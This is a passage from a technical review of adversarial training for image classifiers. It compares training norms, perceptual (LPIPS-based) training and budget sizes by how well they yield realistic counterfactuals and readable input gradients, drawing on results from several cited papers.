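The images came from two ImageNet ResNet-50s. One was an L2-trained network with 57.9% clean accuracy, and the other was the same network after three passes of fine-tuning on L1 and L-infinity attacks, with 57.5%. Each cell gives the FID (lower is better) for images made from test photographs, the FID for images made from unusual photographs, and the average of the two.

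| Limit on the image | L2-trained network | After multi-norm fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| L1, 400 | 13.6, 41.6, 27.6 | 9.6, 35.7, 22.6 |
| L1.5, 50 | 8.4, 24.3, 16.4 | 6.9, 22.6, 14.8 |
| L2, 12 | 8.4, 22.8, 15.6 | 7.9, 23.1, 15.5 |

L1 images scored worst on both networks. L1.5 beat L2 by less than a point on the fine-tuned network and was slightly behind it on the original. Fine-tuning improved the average score by 5.0 under L1, 1.6 under L1.5 and 0.1 under L2, which fits the idea that images come out better when a network has trained against the kind of change the optimizer makes.

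The three budgets are not equivalent, however. Spread evenly across the input, they would change each value by about 0.7/255, 4.5/255 and 7.9/255. The table therefore compares combinations of norm and budget rather than norms alone, and a different L1 budget might have done better.

Eighteen machine-learning researchers who did not work on counterfactual images then judged the fine-tuned network's results for 94 target images. For each image, they saw the L1, L1.5 and L2 versions and could mark any number of them as realistic, as adding meaningful features of the target class, or as subtle but understandable.

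| Limit on the image | Realistic (%) | Meaningful (%) | Subtle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, 400 | 23.5 | 37.5 | 34.7 |
| L1.5, 50 | 38.2 | 63.1 | 49.1 |
| L2, 12 | 33.8 | 64.0 | 41.5 |

L1.5 and L2 brought out features of the target class about equally well (p = 0.6). L1.5 led more clearly on subtlety (p = 0.00005) than on realism (p = 0.02). The test treats the answers as independent, but the same 18 people judged every image, so these p-values are probably too small. People called even the best method's images realistic less than 40% of the time.

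Boreiko and colleagues also checked where the changes fell in 2,048 photographs with an outlined object. They marked the pixels that made up 95% of each change and measured how well these pixels overlapped the object, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The averages were 0.05 for L1, 0.38 for L1.5 and 0.35 for L2. L1 changes landed on the object but covered almost none of it. When the optimizer turned a Samoyed into a Pomeranian, the average change lay 78 pixels from the dog under L2 and 3 pixels under L1.5, but L2 gave higher confidence, 0.99 against 0.94.

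These results mostly test the norm that limits how much an image is altered. The user study kept the network fixed, and its participants saw no images from an L1-trained network. Boreiko and colleagues did not train any network under L1.5.

The images were still useful for finding bad features. Counterfactuals for "Granny Smith" kept showing something like text. Boreiko and colleagues looked through the 1,300 training images of that apple and found watermarks on 90, of which 53 came from one photo agency. When they added that agency's watermark to test images, precision for the class, the share of images labelled "Granny Smith" that really were, fell from 61.1% to 43.8% on the robust network. It fell from 90.3% to 53.2% on a standard ResNet-50, and from 90.3% to 68.3% on a much more accurate network trained with a far larger image collection. Standard networks had learned the same shortcut,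 but their own counterfactuals were too noisy to show it clearly.

In another case, altering an image of a coral reef towards "tiger shark" produced a shark, while altering the same image towards "white shark" produced a grid. Many training photographs of white sharks show parts of a diver's cage.

### Pictures from L1-trained networks

The appendix by Boreiko and colleagues varies the training norm. Its table gives average FIDs for counterfactuals generated under L1.5, with budgets of 6 on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet, and under L2, with budgets of 2.5 and 12.

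| Network and training | Clean (%) | FID, L1.5 images | FID, L2 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, L1 12 | 87.1 | 31.2 | 34.4 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, L2 0.5 | 88.8 | 31.2 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, L-infinity 8/255 | 82.8 | 44.0 | 40.5 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, L2 3 | 57.9 | 16.4 | 15.6 |
| The same, fine-tuned on L1 and L-infinity | 57.5 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| The same, fine-tuned on L1 only | 56.9 | 16.3 | 19.0 |

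Boreiko and colleagues trained seven ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and thought, judging by eye, that the L1-trained network gave the best images, but it only tied with the L2 network on the scores under L1.5 and did worse under L2. On ImageNet, a pass of L1-only fine-tuning did not improve the L1.5 images and made the L2 images clearly worse. L1 training looks usable for generating these images, and better than L-infinity training, but there is no sign that it beats L2 training.

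The case for training on several norms is stronger. Multi-norm fine-tuning of a large L2-trained CIFAR-10 network improved its FID from 51.3 to 31.5 for L1 images, from 32.4 to 26.3 for L1.5 images and from 34.9 to 26.7 for L2 images. Its L2 robust accuracy fell slightly, from 81.7% to 79.2%, so the better L2 images cannot have come from more L2 robustness. Clean accuracy also fell by 3.9 points, and without a control that loses as much accuracy some other way, the cause remains uncertain.

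### Gradients and unit visualizations

Much less is known about the gradients of purely L1-trained networks. Lunk and colleagues' theorem holds for any norm, and under L1 it implies a penalty on the gradient's largest entry, but their experiments cover only L-infinity and L2. The pixel range changes this prediction a little. If the best L1 step on CIFAR-10 changes about 24 values, training should shrink roughly the 24 largest of the gradient's 3,072 entries and not affect the others. Nobody seems to have measured whether L1 training does this.

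There also seem to be no published visualizations of single units from a purely L1-trained network, although Jiang and colleagues have released such networks. Counterfactuals are a poor substitute because they start from a photograph and aim at a whole class. On ImageNet, one pass of fine-tuning can make an L2-trained ResNet-50 robust to L1 attacks, but it may keep many of the features it learned under L2, so only L1 training from scratch would settle what the norm does.

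## What training against a perceptual metric does

The L1, L2 and L-infinity norms measure changes to pixel values, whether or not a person would notice them. Brightening a 224 by 224 image by 0.01 is hard to see and has an L2 norm of about 3.9. Turning five scattered black pixels white has the same L2 norm, but white dots stand out on a dark background. A large change can also be invisible. Shifting an image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel flips every value, the largest change possible, yet the picture looks the same.

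A budget based on visibility would avoid both problems. Training with such a budget makes networks robust to a wider range of attacks. It might also push them towards the features people use, but much less is known about its effect on features, and the one direct test shows no advantage over L2.

### How LPIPS compares two images

The usual stand-in for visibility is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It compares the activations that two images produce in a convolutional network. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, were the first to train classifiers against it. Their version works as follows:

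1. Run both images through the network and record the activations of several layers. In AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, these are the outputs of the first five ReLU functions.
2. At each position in a layer, treat the activations of all channels as a vector and scale it to length 1.
3. Divide by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join the results from all layers into one long vector, φ(x).

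The distance between two images is then d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

For example, a single layer with two positions and two channels might give activations of (3, 4) and (1, 0) for one image, and (6, 8) and (0, 2) for another. After scaling to unit length, both images have (0.6, 0.8) at the first position, so that position adds nothing to the distance, although the activations doubled. At the second position, the difference between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a length of 1.41, and dividing by √2 gives a distance of 1. With five AlexNet layers, the distance can never exceed √10, or about 3.2, which gives some sense of scale for budgets of 0.5 or 1.

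The original LPIPS also multiplies each channel by a weight learned from human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave these weights out.

### The threat model and its attacks

The neural perceptual threat model allows every image within an LPIPS distance ε of the original. This region has a complicated shape, so neither the attack step nor the projection has a simple formula.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose two attacks. One of them, perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD), is designed to find the step that most increases the loss for a given LPIPS distance. This step is proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ with respect to the pixels and g is the loss gradient. The best L2 step is proportional to g. Suppose the loss is equally sensitive to two pixels, but the LPIPS network responds ten times as strongly to the first. An L2 step changes both pixels equally,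 while the perceptual step changes the second pixel a hundred times as much as the first. PPGD uses iterative methods to approximate this step and then the projection.

The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the hard limit with a penalty. It maximizes

loss − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

where x̃ is the altered image. The weight λ starts at 0.01 and rises tenfold after each run that ends outside the budget, for up to five runs. A projection then corrects any excess that remains.

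To find out how visible such changes are, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers an original image and an altered one for a second each, with a short blank between them, and asked whether they were the same. The table gives the share of these altered pairs that workers called different. Workers also called 4.1% of identical pairs different.

| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
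|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2/255: 7% | 4/255: 11% | 8/255: 39% |
| L2 | 2.4: 8% | 4.7: 12% | 9.4: 51% |
| PPGD, LPIPS from AlexNet | 0.25: 7% | 0.5: 9% | 1: 25% |
| LPA, LPIPS from AlexNet | 0.25: 14% | 0.5: 27% | 1: 45% |

Across these and three other kinds of attack, the average AlexNet distance correlated strongly with how often people noticed the change (r = 0.94). Even an untrained network's distances tracked human judgement better than L2 did. But the correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it is weaker evidence about single images. At the same LPIPS budget of 0.5, people noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's. PPGD may have left part of its budget unused, but the gap still suggests that attacks with the same LPIPS budget can differ in how visible their changes are.

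### Training with a cheaper attack

LPA is too slow to run at every training step, so perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses Fast-LPA. Fast-LPA makes a single run of ten steps, raising λ from 1 to 10, and skips the projection, so its images can exceed the budget. On CIFAR-10, training without projection at a budget of 0.4 gave about the same results as training with it at 0.5, so a PAT network's effective budget is somewhat larger than the stated one.

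The network that computes LPIPS can be fixed, such as AlexNet, or it can be the classifier being trained. Laidlaw and colleagues call the second option self-bounded. The metric then changes along with the classifier, so an ε of 0.5 may allow different image changes at the end of training than at the start. The two options also put distances on different scales. For the same set of attacked CIFAR-10 images, the average distance was 1.13 under AlexNet and 0.88 under a PAT-trained ResNet-50. Laidlaw and colleagues used a budget of 1 with AlexNet and 0.5 for self-bounded training. When they lowered the AlexNet budget to 0.7, clean accuracy rose from 71.6% to 80.0%, close to the self-bounded network's 82.4%. Most of the original accuracy gap therefore came from the budget.

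### Accuracy and robustness to other attacks

The next table compares ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. The spatial attack shifts pixels slightly, and the recolouring attack changes colours consistently across the image. The last column gives the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack shown. For ImageNet-100, the network must also classify them correctly under an attack on JPEG compression. The test budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for L-infinity and 1 for L2, and those on ImageNet-100 are 4/255 for L-infinity and 4.7 for L2.

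| Dataset and training | Clean (%) | L-infinity (%) | L2 (%) | Spatial (%) | Recolouring (%) | All attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, PAT self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-10, PAT with AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |
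| ImageNet-100, L-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-100, L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| ImageNet-100, PAT self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |
| ImageNet-100, PAT with AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 |

Standard networks had clean accuracies of 94.8% and 89.1%, so PAT lowers clean accuracy substantially. But PAT networks did far better against spatial and recolouring attacks, which were not used in their training. Attacking only the training images that the network already classifies correctly raises PAT's clean accuracy. When the self-bounded CIFAR-10 network was trained on attacks against every image, its clean accuracy was 74.5%.

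On ImageNet-100, the L2 network and the PAT network with AlexNet have almost the same clean accuracy and the same L2 robust accuracy, but the PAT network withstands all attacks on twice as many images. This makes them a good pair for comparing features, though nobody seems to have done so.

PAT networks are still weak within their own threat model. The CIFAR-10 network trained with AlexNet at a budget of 1 had only 9.8% accuracy against LPA at 0.5, and the best ImageNet-100 network had 2.4%. Fast-LPA may be too weak for training, as early L1 attacks were. If so, these networks show the effects of approximate perceptual training rather than those of a full defence.

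In the main successor, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) aimed instead for classifiers that cope with blur, noise, bad weather and similar damage. They replaced the LPIPS limit with perturbations to the activations of individual layers, which trains much faster and works at least as well for that purpose. They also found that ordinary L2 training helps if the budget is small enough. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy on corrupted images from 74.6% to 83.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.6%. Comparing perceptual training with a large-budget L2 baseline can therefore exaggerate its advantage, at least on corrupted images.

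### What is known about the features

Under the linear approximation used earlier for L1, L2 and L-infinity training, a small LPIPS budget implies a penalty of ε√(gᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹g) on the gradient. In the two-pixel example, the gradient at the first pixel counts a tenth as much as the gradient at the second. The classifier can stay sensitive to changes that strongly affect the LPIPS network, but has to become less sensitive to changes that barely affect the LPIPS network. With a fixed AlexNet, the classifier's gradients should therefore come to resemble AlexNet's sensitivities, whether or not these match a person's.

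The effects of self-bounded training are harder to predict. A pixel change that strongly alters the classifier's own activations uses up the budget quickly, so the attack rarely uses that change, and training has little direct effect on that part of the gradient. There seem to be no published gradient measurements for either kind of PAT network. Laidlaw and colleagues show attacked images but no saliency maps or feature visualizations.

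The only direct evidence is in the appendix to Boreiko and colleagues' paper. They made counterfactual images with the self-bounded CIFAR-10 network, limiting the changes to an L2 norm of 2.5. They saw "strong artefacts" in the examples they show, and judged the images from L2-trained networks to be the best.

The scores are less clear. The PAT network's FIDs of 18.8 on test images and 49.0 on unusual images average 33.9, slightly better than the 34.9 of a large L2-trained network with much higher clean accuracy. The paper's ResNet-18s are a fairer comparison because their clean accuracy is similar to the PAT network's. They averaged about 32 after L2 training and 40.5 after L-infinity training. The architectures differ, but the two sets of results should be comparable because one other network appears in both with identical scores. On this evidence, perceptual training produces counterfactuals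 about as good as those from L2 training and better than those from L-infinity training.

As in the earlier comparisons of norms, drawing the images within an L2 budget may favour L2 training. An LPIPS budget might suit a PAT network better, but no one seems to have made that comparison. No study appears to show that perceptual training beats L2 training for interpretation on any other measure, either.

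LPIPS is common in interpretability work, but mostly for purposes other than training the classifier. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) notes that researchers have widely adopted it when generating counterfactuals, to keep them close to the original image.

### Blind spots in the metric

The main objection to using LPIPS as a budget is that an attack can fool the neural network that computes it. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for L-infinity changes of at most 0.05 that maximized the LPIPS distance from the original image. They pushed nearly all ImageNet-100 validation images past a distance of 0.5, beyond which they expect people to notice a difference.

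Their claim that a change of 0.05 is nearly imperceptible is doubtful. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people noticed 39% of L-infinity changes of 8/255 (0.031), though those attacks targeted robust classifiers and may have been easier to see. The better evidence comes from a test in which LPIPS predicts which of two distorted images people find closer to a reference. For one family of distortions, attacks of 8/255 lowered LPIPS's accuracy from 83.5% to about 69%.

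If LPIPS assigns a large distance to an invisible change, the training attack may not make that change, and the classifier never learns to ignore it. If LPIPS assigns a small distance to a visible change, the attack can alter the object itself, and the classifier learns a label that a person might reject for the altered image.

One defence of PAT is that LPIPS only has to be better than a pixel norm, and the study of visibility suggests that it is. Self-bounded training might also fix some of the metric's blind spots, since the network that supplies the metric becomes robust during training. But the metric then depends on what the classifier learns.

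As a remedy, Ghazanfari and colleagues proposed a robust metric, R-LPIPS, which they trained on attacked images, changing only the channel weights and leaving AlexNet as it was. In the test above, its accuracy under attack was about 74% to 75%, a modest improvement. They then attacked PAT networks on CIFAR-10 within an R-LPIPS distance of 0.5. The accuracy of the network trained with AlexNet fell from 26.6% to 4.3% against the PPGD version of the attack and from 9.8% to 0.2% against the LPA version. This result is hard to interpret because R-LPIPS gives much smaller distances than LPIPS for their attacked images, so a limit of 0.5 may allow larger changes. They describe the altered images as looking unchanged but did not test this with people.

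Later metrics are much stronger. *LipSim* (2023) is provably robust to small L2 changes. It was trained to imitate DreamSim, a metric tuned on human judgements. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* compares both with metrics based on CLIP encoders adversarially trained at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The scores show how often each metric agrees with people about which of two images is more like a third, before and after an L-infinity attack of 4/255 on the third image.

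| Metric | Agreement (%) | Agreement under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim, three encoders | 96.2 | 0.5 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1 | 32.8 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, standard | 87.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, robust | 92.3 | 81.9 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, robust, then tuned on human judgements | 95.0 | 87.2 |

DreamSim's scores show that tuning on human judgements does not remove the blind spots. Adversarial training removed many of them and brought CLIP closer to human judgement on unaltered images. But the improvement depends on the test. On small image patches with distortions such as blur, the robust CLIP metric in the fifth row agreed with people 74.1% of the time without an attack and 26.8% under attack.

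Robust metrics already help generate counterfactual images. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) explain standard classifiers by moving through the outputs of an image generator, measuring distance with the activations of a robust ResNet-50. On animal photographs, their images had an FID of 8.3, against 12.7 for a method that used the standard classifier's own features. Their method also starts from a path to a real image of the target class, so the metric may not account for the whole improvement. When they changed only the metric, the robust features gave the smoothest transitions between two images, judged by eye.

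None of this shows what a classifier would learn if a robust metric defined its training budget. Ghazanfari and colleagues suggested training with R-LPIPS in 2023, but no such network seems to have appeared since. Using robust CLIP instead would make the choice of norm matter again, because its robustness comes from L-infinity training, and a classifier trained against it might inherit features that this norm favours.

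## How to choose the radius

Once the norm is fixed, the budget determines how much of a network's sensitivity to its input remains after training. At ε = 0, the input gradients look like noise. At a very large ε, the network can hardly tell its classes apart, and its gradients carry little information. The most readable gradients should lie in between, and common advice is to use a small L2 budget to get them. The best-developed theory also predicts an intermediate optimum but doesn't give its value, and experimental results differ on where it is.

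### Changes along and off the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, assume that photographs occupy only a thin, curved surface, the data manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. A small change that lengthens a dog's ear or moves a shadow produces another plausible photograph, so it runs along the manifold, whereas adding faint speckle moves the image off it. Near any image the manifold is almost flat, so every small change splits into a part along it and a part perpendicular to it. The gradient g splits in the same way, into g_on and g_off.

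Their theory links two quantities. One compares how much a class score f changes under the off-manifold part of some random noise u with how much it changes under all of it:

average of [f(x + u_off) − f(x)]² / average of [f(x + u) − f(x)]²

The other is the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold, ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖². By the theorem, the two are equal when the noise is Gaussian and very weak. For weak noise u, f changes by about g·u, and the average of (g·u)² is the noise variance times ‖g‖². Keeping only the off-manifold noise replaces ‖g‖² with ‖g_off‖², and the variance cancels in the ratio.

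Suppose a gradient has a part of length 3 along the manifold and a part of length 4 off it. The off-manifold part makes up 64% of the squared length, and the saliency map looks mostly like speckle. If training shrinks that part to length 1 and leaves the other unchanged, its share drops to 10%. The gradient is then close to a change that could turn one photograph into another, which is presumably why people can read it.

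A plausible change to an image can be unrelated to its class, such as a different lawn behind a dog. Srinivas and colleagues therefore separate the signal, the pixels that carry information about the class, from the distractor, the pixels that carry none. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier contain only signal. That classifier's gradient for "dog" is the direction that makes the image more probable as a dog, minus a weighted average of the corresponding directions for all classes. The lawn contributes equally to the direction for every class, so it cancels.

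They then hypothesize that people find gradients readable exactly when they lie on the signal part of the manifold. To test part of this, they placed a letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit as a distractor. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the "A" than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a robust network. In a real dataset with 1,000 varied classes, almost any background gives some information about the class, so there may be no distractor for the gradient to leave out.

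### Why a small penalty helps and a large one hurts

An L2 attack may move an image in any direction, so the penalty it implies applies to the whole gradient, both along the manifold and off it. But the ordinary part of the loss depends only on real images, which lie on the manifold. It rises if the network becomes less sensitive along the manifold, because the network needs that sensitivity to tell the classes apart, but it doesn't change if the network becomes less sensitive off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a penalty should therefore remove the off-manifold part first.

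A linear model shows the effect. Suppose it is trained to predict the sum of the first two of its three inputs, which are independent and have mean zero. The first has variance 1 and the second has variance 0.01. The third is always zero in the data, so changing it leads off the manifold. Training minimizes the average squared error plus λ times the squared length of the weights, which in a linear model are the input gradient. The learned weight on an input with variance v is v/(v + λ).

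| λ | Weight on input 1 | Weight on input 2 | Weight on input 3 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | any value | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0026 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.26 |

Without a penalty, the third weight stays at its initial value, which is the linear counterpart of a noisy saliency map. The smallest penalty removes this weight and barely affects performance. As λ grows, the model stops using the faint input and then relies much less on the strong one, although the correct answer depends equally on both. If fine detail in photographs behaves like the faint input, it should be the first useful feature that a large budget removes.

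The separation can't be this clean in deep networks, because they are not linear and photographs vary at least slightly in nearly every direction. Srinivas and colleagues base their case on experiments and say they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training produces off-manifold robustness in deep networks.

### Alignment measured across budgets

They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including PGD under L2, a direct penalty on the gradient's length, and training on noisy images, each at many strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. It compressed each image to 128 numbers, which gave 128 directions along the manifold out of 3,072 in total. They then measured how much each classifier's output changed when random noise moved an image along these directions or perpendicular to them.

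Readability was harder to measure, because nobody has the gradients of the best possible classifier to compare with. They instead used the score of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. The score is the direction in pixel space that makes an image more probable. They treated the score and the classifier's input gradient as pictures, measured the LPIPS distance between them, and took a smaller distance to mean better alignment.

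The three training methods in their main comparison gave the same sequence as the training became stronger:

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Clean accuracy | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | high | high | high | low |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | low | high | high | highest |
| Excessive robustness | low | low | falls steeply | falls |

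"Bayes-aligned" refers to the Bayes classifier, the best possible one. The curves come from ten random seeds, so the peak is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The paper plots the peak and calls the best amount of robustness "intermediate", but doesn't recommend a budget.

On full-size ImageNet images, by contrast, alignment kept rising as the budget grew. Srinivas and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18s released by Salman and colleagues. At the largest L2 budget, 5, the ResNet-18 is about 24 points less accurate than its standard counterpart. Srinivas and colleagues also trained their own ResNet-18s on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images and raised the budget further, and alignment and accuracy both eventually declined.

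The released networks may not reach the radius where alignment peaks. Scaled by √d, an L2 budget of 5 on a full-size image corresponds to about 0.7 on CIFAR-10, which is not extreme. But the ImageNet result weakens the idea that alignment is best while accuracy is still high, because alignment was still improving after a large loss of accuracy. A ResNet-18 is small for 1,000 classes, so part of that loss may come from its limited capacity rather than from excessive robustness.

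Either way, these results suggest that gradient readability peaks at an unknown ε, which on full-size ImageNet seems to be 5 or above by this measure. They do not support a claim that ImageNet gradients are most readable at a small ε, so a smaller budget has to be justified by accuracy, or by some use of the features that a large budget harms.

The measure has weaknesses. A diffusion model's score describes the whole picture, including the background. According to the theory, an ideal classifier's gradient would leave out any background that carries no class information, so the measure would rate it lower. The diffusion model's score also depends on a noise level, which Srinivas and colleagues chose in advance to make the scores look good. A higher level generally brings out coarser structure, which could favour networks trained at larger budgets. LPIPS was developed for comparing photographs,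 so its results on gradient maps are less certain.

### Readable gradients at small budgets

The main evidence for small budgets comes from Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*. They trained WideResNet-28-10s on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity at four budgets and compared them with a standard network. The last two columns show accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack.

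| Training budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked at 4/255 (%) | Attacked at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.88 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 90.95 | 34.33 | 4.53 |
| 2/255 | 90.88 | 50.76 | 14.41 |
| 4/255 | 89.79 | 61.28 | 27.30 |
| 8/255 | 87.25 | 73.99 | 47.37 |

The standard network's gradients looked like a noisy version of the image. The gradients of networks trained at every budget from 1/255 up followed the image's structure. Large attacks of 32/255 also produced recognizable changes on all of these networks, such as turning a cat into a dog or a frog into a deer. This evidence suggests that a CIFAR-10 network can have readable gradients without losing clean accuracy, even if it barely resists attacks at the usual 8/255.

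Training at 1/255 probably reduces accuracy more than this comparison suggests. The standard network's 90.88% is about four points below the standard network on RobustBench, so the whole series seems to have had a short or basic training run. A better-trained standard network might have been more accurate than the one trained at 1/255. The paper also shows the gradients only as example pictures, which establish that 1/255 is enough to make structure visible but not whether the gradients at 8/255 are better, worse or equally good.

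Aggarwal and colleagues also tested the networks on tasks with numerical scores. In one, a network trained only on species labels, with no boxes around the birds, had to find the bird in a photograph from the CUB bird dataset. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, is more than 0.5. In the third column the network is given the species, and in the fourth it must also identify the species.

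| ResNet-50 training budget | Species accuracy (%) | Bird found, species given (%) | Bird found and species right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.12 | 60.37 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | 78.69 | 77.93 | 61.03 |
| 1 | 75.88 | 74.55 | 55.89 |
| 2 | 70.02 | 69.93 | 50.10 |

The smallest budget improved localization by 17.6 points and reduced accuracy by 2.4 points. Larger budgets did worse on every measure. Species misclassification can't explain the decline in the third column, because the network received the correct species there. A budget below 0.5 might have done better still, since the experiments included none between 0 and 0.5.

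The paper does not say which norm the bird networks used. If it was L2, a budget of 0.5 is small by ImageNet standards. If it was L-infinity, the figures probably mean 0.5/255, 1/255 and 2/255, because the paper labels its CIFAR-10 networks that way. The bird networks lost 2.4 and 5.2 points of accuracy at the first two budgets, close to the 2.6 and 5.4 points that Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost on ImageNet at L2 budgets of 0.5 and 1. This is weak evidence for L2, because classifying bird species is a different task and the resemblance could be a coincidence. People who cite this table in favour of a small L2 budget are therefore assuming that the norm was L2.

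Small budgets also did well when Aggarwal and colleagues tested networks on a dataset they had not trained on. A standard network trained on photographs of house numbers recognized 54.0% of MNIST digits. Adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 raised this to 76.0%, and 4/255 raised it to 77.3%, but 8/255 gave only 69.3%. Adding weak random noise to the house-number images gave 74.7%, so much of the gain did not require an attack. For networks trained on MNIST and tested on digits from the US postal service, a budget of 0.1 raised accuracy from 75.1% to 82.4%, while 0.3 gave slightly lower accuracy than standard training.

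### The best budget depends on the detail that matters

Salman and colleagues found that the best radius depends on the dataset. They reused networks trained on ImageNet for 12 other classification tasks. In the simplest version, they kept the network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its representation. This tests how useful the features are, whether or not a person can interpret them. The best robust network was more accurate than the best standard one, by 95.5% to 81.3% on CIFAR-10 and by 44.2% to 38.5% on a dataset of aircraft models.

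The best L2 budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100. For the other ten datasets, budgets about ten times smaller tended to work better.

Their explanation is that some tasks depend on smaller image differences than others. They illustrate it with images that are black except for one pixel, whose value is 0 for one class and δ for the other. A standard network can separate the classes however small δ is, but a robust network has learned to ignore changes up to ε, so it cannot separate them if δ is smaller than ε. Similarly, telling two aircraft models apart may depend on a window or an engine, and training with a large budget teaches the network to ignore changes of that size.

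CIFAR-10 images have no such detail, and enlarging them to ImageNet size, as Salman and colleagues did to reuse the networks, doesn't add it. A budget of 3 on the enlarged images corresponds to about 0.43 on the originals, close to the usual 0.5.

They tested the explanation by shrinking the images in all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging them again, which removed the fine detail. The curves of accuracy against ε then looked almost the same as those for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They call this evidence supportive but not conclusive, because resolution is only a crude stand-in for the size of the differences that matter.

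This fits the linear example, where a growing penalty removes the faint input before the strong one. It may also explain why the bird networks did best at the smallest budget, since bird species often differ in small markings. Seeing how a network tells sparrow species apart probably requires a smaller ε than seeing how it tells birds from trucks.

Changing the architecture, as well as the budget, can improve features. Salman and colleagues compared six architectures, all trained at ε = 3, whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 41.0% to 66.1%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning rose almost steadily with ImageNet accuracy, from 96.0% to 98.7%. A stronger architecture may therefore recover some of the accuracy lost by training at a given ε.

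Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, varied the strength of a different defence, randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the image. Increasing the standard deviation of the noise, σ, makes the classifier more robust and less accurate, much as increasing ε does. The method guarantees that the prediction stays the same within some L2 distance of the image.

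Kaur and colleagues used ResNet-50s trained on noisy ImageNet images, and changed photographs by an L2 distance of up to 40 to raise the score of a chosen class. With training noise of σ = 0.25, features of the class tended to appear scattered across the picture. With σ = 1, they tended to form a single coherent object, and σ = 0.5 gave results in between. The researchers judged this by eye, using randomly chosen photographs and target classes.

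The σ used in the experiment can't be converted into an adversarial budget. On an ImageNet crop, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical L2 length of about 194, but random noise is far less harmful than an attack of the same length, and the distance within which robustness is guaranteed is much smaller. Still, the experiment gives a reason to prefer stronger training when the goal is pictures of whole objects. Scattered features may not be a drawback for someone interested in parts, such as eyes or wheels.

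### Getting aligned gradients without a larger budget

If robustness is what makes gradients readable, getting clearer gradients means raising ε and accepting lower accuracy. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) tested the converse in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* They trained networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any attacked images, then measured the networks' robustness.

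Their loss adds a term for each class to the usual loss. The term is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the network's gradient for that class and a target gradient, so it rewards matching the target's direction and ignores the gradient's length. The simplest target points from the current image towards an arbitrary training image of the class. Another points towards the average image of the class. The most principled target uses a diffusion model, taking the direction that makes an image more probable as a member of the class and subtracting the direction that makes it more probable in general.

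The table shows results for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is against AutoAttack, at 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity.

| Training | Clean (%) | L2 (%) | L-infinity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| gradients towards one image per class | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
| gradients towards the class average | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
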